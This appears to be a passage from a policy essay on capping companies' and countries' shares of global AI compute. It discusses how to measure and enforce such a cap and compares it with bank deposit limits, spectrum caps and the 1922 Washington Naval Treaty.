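A cap on the compute a company uses could also hurt the public. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, so if its products became much more popular, it might have to turn customers away or cut research. Legislators could exempt chips that serve customers, but a company could switch those chips to research or hacking in an emergency. The simplest arrangement might be two caps, a lower one on the compute a company uses and a higher one on the compute it owns if it rents most of its chips to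 independent tenants.

A cap on each company's share of compute would not stop one country from dominating. Eight American companies with 9 per cent each would all comply with a 10 per cent cap, yet together they would have 72 per cent of the world's compute under one government. This gap is serious because the US government has power over American companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic shut off two models with only a letter. But a cap on countries would be far harder to agree on. If the United States had 72 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would have to hand over 4.4 million to meet a 50 per cent limit, about four times what all Chinese companies officially owned.

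Alliances complicate a national cap further. If each member of the European Union counted as a separate actor, the Union as a whole could have many times the American limit. If the Union counted as one actor, the cap might eventually restrict the joint projects through which middle powers hope to catch up. Europe now has so little compute that it would be well below the cap under either definition.

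### A share of what?

Capping an actor's percentage of the world's compute requires a count of the world's AI chips, and there is no official one. Epoch AI estimates from company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports that 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI's share is 9 per cent if the total is 20 million and 15 per cent if it is 12 million, so lawyers could dispute at length whether it had broken a 10 per cent cap.

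The effect of a cap also depends on the unit used to measure compute. China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10 per cent by computing power, according to Banyan Hill. Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for differences in power between chips, but it measures only a chip's top speed at one kind of arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute in H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold. A company could stay under a cap set in H100-equivalents and still gain extra capacity to run agents by buying chips that suited them unusually well.

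The timing of the count would also matter, because the total changes so quickly. If the world's compute tripled in a year, a company limited to 10 per cent of last year's total could have only 3.3 per cent of this year's. Basing the limit on a forecast would avoid that, but if growth then fell short of the forecast, companies that had bought chips in good faith would be over the limit. Officials could publish a new total every quarter and give companies a few months to adjust.

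### Getting a company under the cap

Governments could enforce a cap most easily by controlling who gets new chips, since so few factories make them. In March 2026, the Trump administration was drafting rules for foreign buyers that included some of the steps a cap would need. According to RANE's *U.S. White House Weighs Regulations Restricting AI Chip Shipments Abroad* (2026), buyers who wanted large amounts of compute would need clearance before applying for an export licence, and might have to disclose their business models or admit American inspectors. Those rules would depend on the size of a purchase, but a share cap would also require officials to know how much compute the buyer and everyone else already had.

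*Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that under the Biden rule's country caps, a seller couldn't tell whether a sale would put a country over its limit unless an agency collected sales data from the whole industry, including foreign companies. That is a good reason not to leave the calculation to sellers. A company cap might be easier to run, because only four companies owned more than 10 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025 and officials would need precise figures only for buyers near the limit. They would still need a decent estimate of total compute, which depends on the same chip tracking as a treaty would.

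Allocation could bring a company under the cap without a forced sale. If everyone else's stock of compute tripled in a year, as the world's did in 2025, Google's share would fall from 25 to 20 per cent after about three months of buying nothing, and to 10 per cent after a year. Allocation would be gentler than breaking up a company, but the officials who approved deliveries could favour their friends. A published formula would leave them less discretion than case-by-case licences.

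Leasing rules would leave the chips where they are. Google could keep its 5 million chips if it rented those above the limit to independent customers on long contracts that it couldn't cancel. This would suit a company that already rents out much of its hardware, and customers would barely notice. Leases would restrain an owner that feared the courts, but because the owner would still physically control the chips, they would do little in the extreme case of a company or faction trying to seize power.

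Forced sales, or divestiture, would transfer the chips permanently. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, Google would have to sell about $31 billion worth of chips to meet a 20 per cent cap. Under a 10 per cent cap, the four companies above it would have to sell about $165 billion worth. Used chips would sell for less, especially if several companies had to sell at once. The most eager buyers might be OpenAI and Anthropic, which want to own more hardware. Selling to them would spread ownership but strengthen the developers that train the most powerful models, so capping ownership without capping use could increase the danger the cap was meant to reduce.

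Limiting cluster size, for example through the slower connections between chips that Sastry and colleagues discuss, restricts what a company can train. It can't replace these measures, because the company could still own any number of small clusters and run copies of a finished model on them.

### What rivals would do

A cap on each actor can't prevent several of them from working together. Two companies that each have 10 per cent of the compute and share models and plans have as much between them as one company with 20 per cent. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and supply its compute, so the industry already has groups that a regulator might count as one actor.

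Officials could count companies as one actor if they pooled their chips, shared unreleased weights or gave each other a say in major decisions. But a rule that also combined companies' shares whenever they agreed on a safety pause would penalize the cooperation they need to slow down together, which advocates of pacing want. Officials could avoid this by permitting agreements that only restrict what companies do, provided the companies publish the terms, and by combining their shares when an agreement lets them do more.

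A lower cap should make collusion harder, because more companies would have to take part and any of them could expose the plot. Controlling a majority of compute would take at least six companies under a 10 per cent cap, compared with three under a 20 per cent cap. But colluders may not need a majority. If defenders are scattered and slow to organise, a group with 30 per cent could do a lot of damage before the holders of the other 70 per cent acted together.

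A company could also use front companies to hide its chips, much as smugglers disguise who is buying theirs. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers got between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Governments can spot disguised trade by comparing such records, but often only after the chips have arrived.

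It would be harder for Google or Microsoft to do the same at home. To raise its share of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents secretly from 10 to 15 per cent, a company would need to hide more than a million of them, along with their electricity, staff and financing, and deceive its auditors and investors. A listed company would be more likely to exploit loopholes in the definition of ownership. Outright concealment is a bigger risk with states and the firms they favour.

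A cap in one country could also weaken its companies against foreign ones. The United States currently has a large lead, however. All Chinese companies together officially own about as much compute as Oracle, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A 10 per cent cap on American companies would not let a Chinese developer overtake them in hardware any time soon. If the chips they gave up went to other American companies, the country would have as many as before.

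In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, written for a Georgetown University research centre, Corrigan replies that competition among developers would make the United States more resilient against economic disruption, technological surprise and other dangers. That seems right for a country that might otherwise depend on one supplier. It is less convincing if a foreign state pools its companies' chips for one enormous project, because ten capped American companies couldn't quickly do the same. A government could allow temporary pooling in an emergency, but that would give a leader who wanted to concentrate power a reason to declare one.

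The cap might also have to apply to chips sold abroad. If American companies couldn't buy all of Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would look for other customers, some of whom might be less careful or less friendly to the United States. The United States could combine the cap with export controls, but this would spread compute among American companies while keeping it concentrated in one country.

Some people would object that a cap removes the lead that lets a careful developer slow down. In some race models, a small lead does leave less room for caution, but in others, evenly matched firms can start coordinating their pace more easily. A cap may also affect leads less than either side expects. Anthropic used about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet in September 2026 its best model scored 164 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 166 for OpenAI's. A company could keep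 a lead in methods under a cap. Supporters can add that a common limit on research compute would give every developer time to work on safety, whoever was ahead.

A share cap by itself could make the industry grow faster. Under a 20 per cent cap, a company at the limit can add one chip whenever others add four, so it gains by helping smaller companies build, perhaps by lending them money for data centres or selling them its chip designs. Chips would be spread among more companies, but the total would rise sooner, and so would the size of the models everyone could train. Governments could remove this incentive by setting the cap as a share of a fixed total and raising that total on a schedule, which would also cap the world's total compute.

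### Bank deposits, radio spectrum and battleships

Since 1994, American law has barred regulators from approving an interstate bank merger if the combined bank would hold more than 10 per cent of the country's deposits. But a bank can pass that cap by attracting more customers, as JPMorgan Chase did. The law also makes an exception for failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan to buy First Republic Bank in 2023.

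The exception for internal growth would make a similar cap on compute almost useless. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute in use at the end of that year was new. Companies had bought it from manufacturers, and a law about mergers would not have restricted those purchases. An exception like the one for failing banks could also weaken the cap. If an AI bust bankrupted smaller companies, the largest would be best able to buy their data centres, and officials might let them in order to protect customers and lenders.

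Regulators know how much each bank holds in deposits because banks have to report it. Governments could require large owners of AI chips to report their holdings too, but would still have to work out who controlled a rented chip, whereas a deposit clearly sits with one bank.

The cap on radio spectrum worked more like the chip allocation described above. In 1994, the Federal Communications Commission limited each mobile phone company to 45 megahertz in any area, or 25 per cent of the roughly 180 megahertz then available for mobile service, which left room for at least four competitors in every market. To stop companies from hiding their holdings, the commission generally counted a licence towards the limit of anyone with a stake of 20 per cent or more in the company that held it. Unlike the deposit cap, this limit applied however a company acquired its spectrum.

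After mobile companies complained that they needed more spectrum for new services, the commission raised the cap to 55 megahertz in 2001 and abolished it at the start of 2003. The commission has judged deals case by case since then. Mergers reduced the number of national carriers from six to four by the end of 2005 and to three in 2020. Ending the cap made these mergers easier, but the high cost of building national networks also encouraged them, so they don't show how many carriers the cap would have preserved.

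AI companies could make the same complaint with more force. The 45-megahertz limit became a burden as people used their phones more, and demand for compute is growing much faster. A cap set as a percentage of total compute would rise automatically as the total grew, unlike a fixed limit in megahertz. But a leading company would still want more than the cap allowed, and it could tell legislators that the cap was holding the country back. Spectrum was also easier to control, because the government issued the licences and knew how much spectrum existed.

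The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for sharing out power among states. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers each of five countries could have.

| Country | Tonnage limit | Share of the five countries' total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 31 per cent |
| Britain | 525,000 | 31 per cent |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18 per cent |
| France | 175,000 | 10 per cent |
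| Italy | 175,000 | 10 per cent |

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty ended an expensive arms race. The signatories scrapped dozens of finished and half-built ships and mostly stopped building battleships for more than a decade. But the treaty limited total tonnage as well as each country's share, so no country could keep its place in the ratio by building faster. A cap on each actor's share of compute wouldn't limit the total, so actors could keep racing to build more.

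The signatories then competed in areas the treaty had left open. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so they built more cruisers until another treaty limited the number in 1930. Japan also built cruisers heavier than the rules allowed. The United States and Japan turned some of the large hulls they would have had to scrap into aircraft carriers, which the treaty permitted within limits. Carriers mattered more than battleships in the next war. Under a cap on chips, companies would similarly put more effort into algorithms and into any hardware that the official unit undercounted.

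The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* compares the challenges of AI development to those the naval treaty's signatories faced, but says there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain". The think tank points out that parameter counts don't track capability and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. This is a strong objection to limits on research or models, but a weaker one to a limit on chips, which inspectors can count and convert into a common unit. Tonnage was also a rough measure of a fleet's strength, but it was good enough for the treaty to last 14 years.

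A treaty that sets unequal limits formally ranks the states that sign it, and a rising power has the most reason to reject that ranking. Many Japanese naval officers resented a limit set at 60 per cent of the American and British ones. In December 1934, Japan announced that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. China has about a tenth of the compute supplied since 2022 and hopes to catch up, so its leaders would be unlikely to sign a treaty that fixed anything like today's shares.
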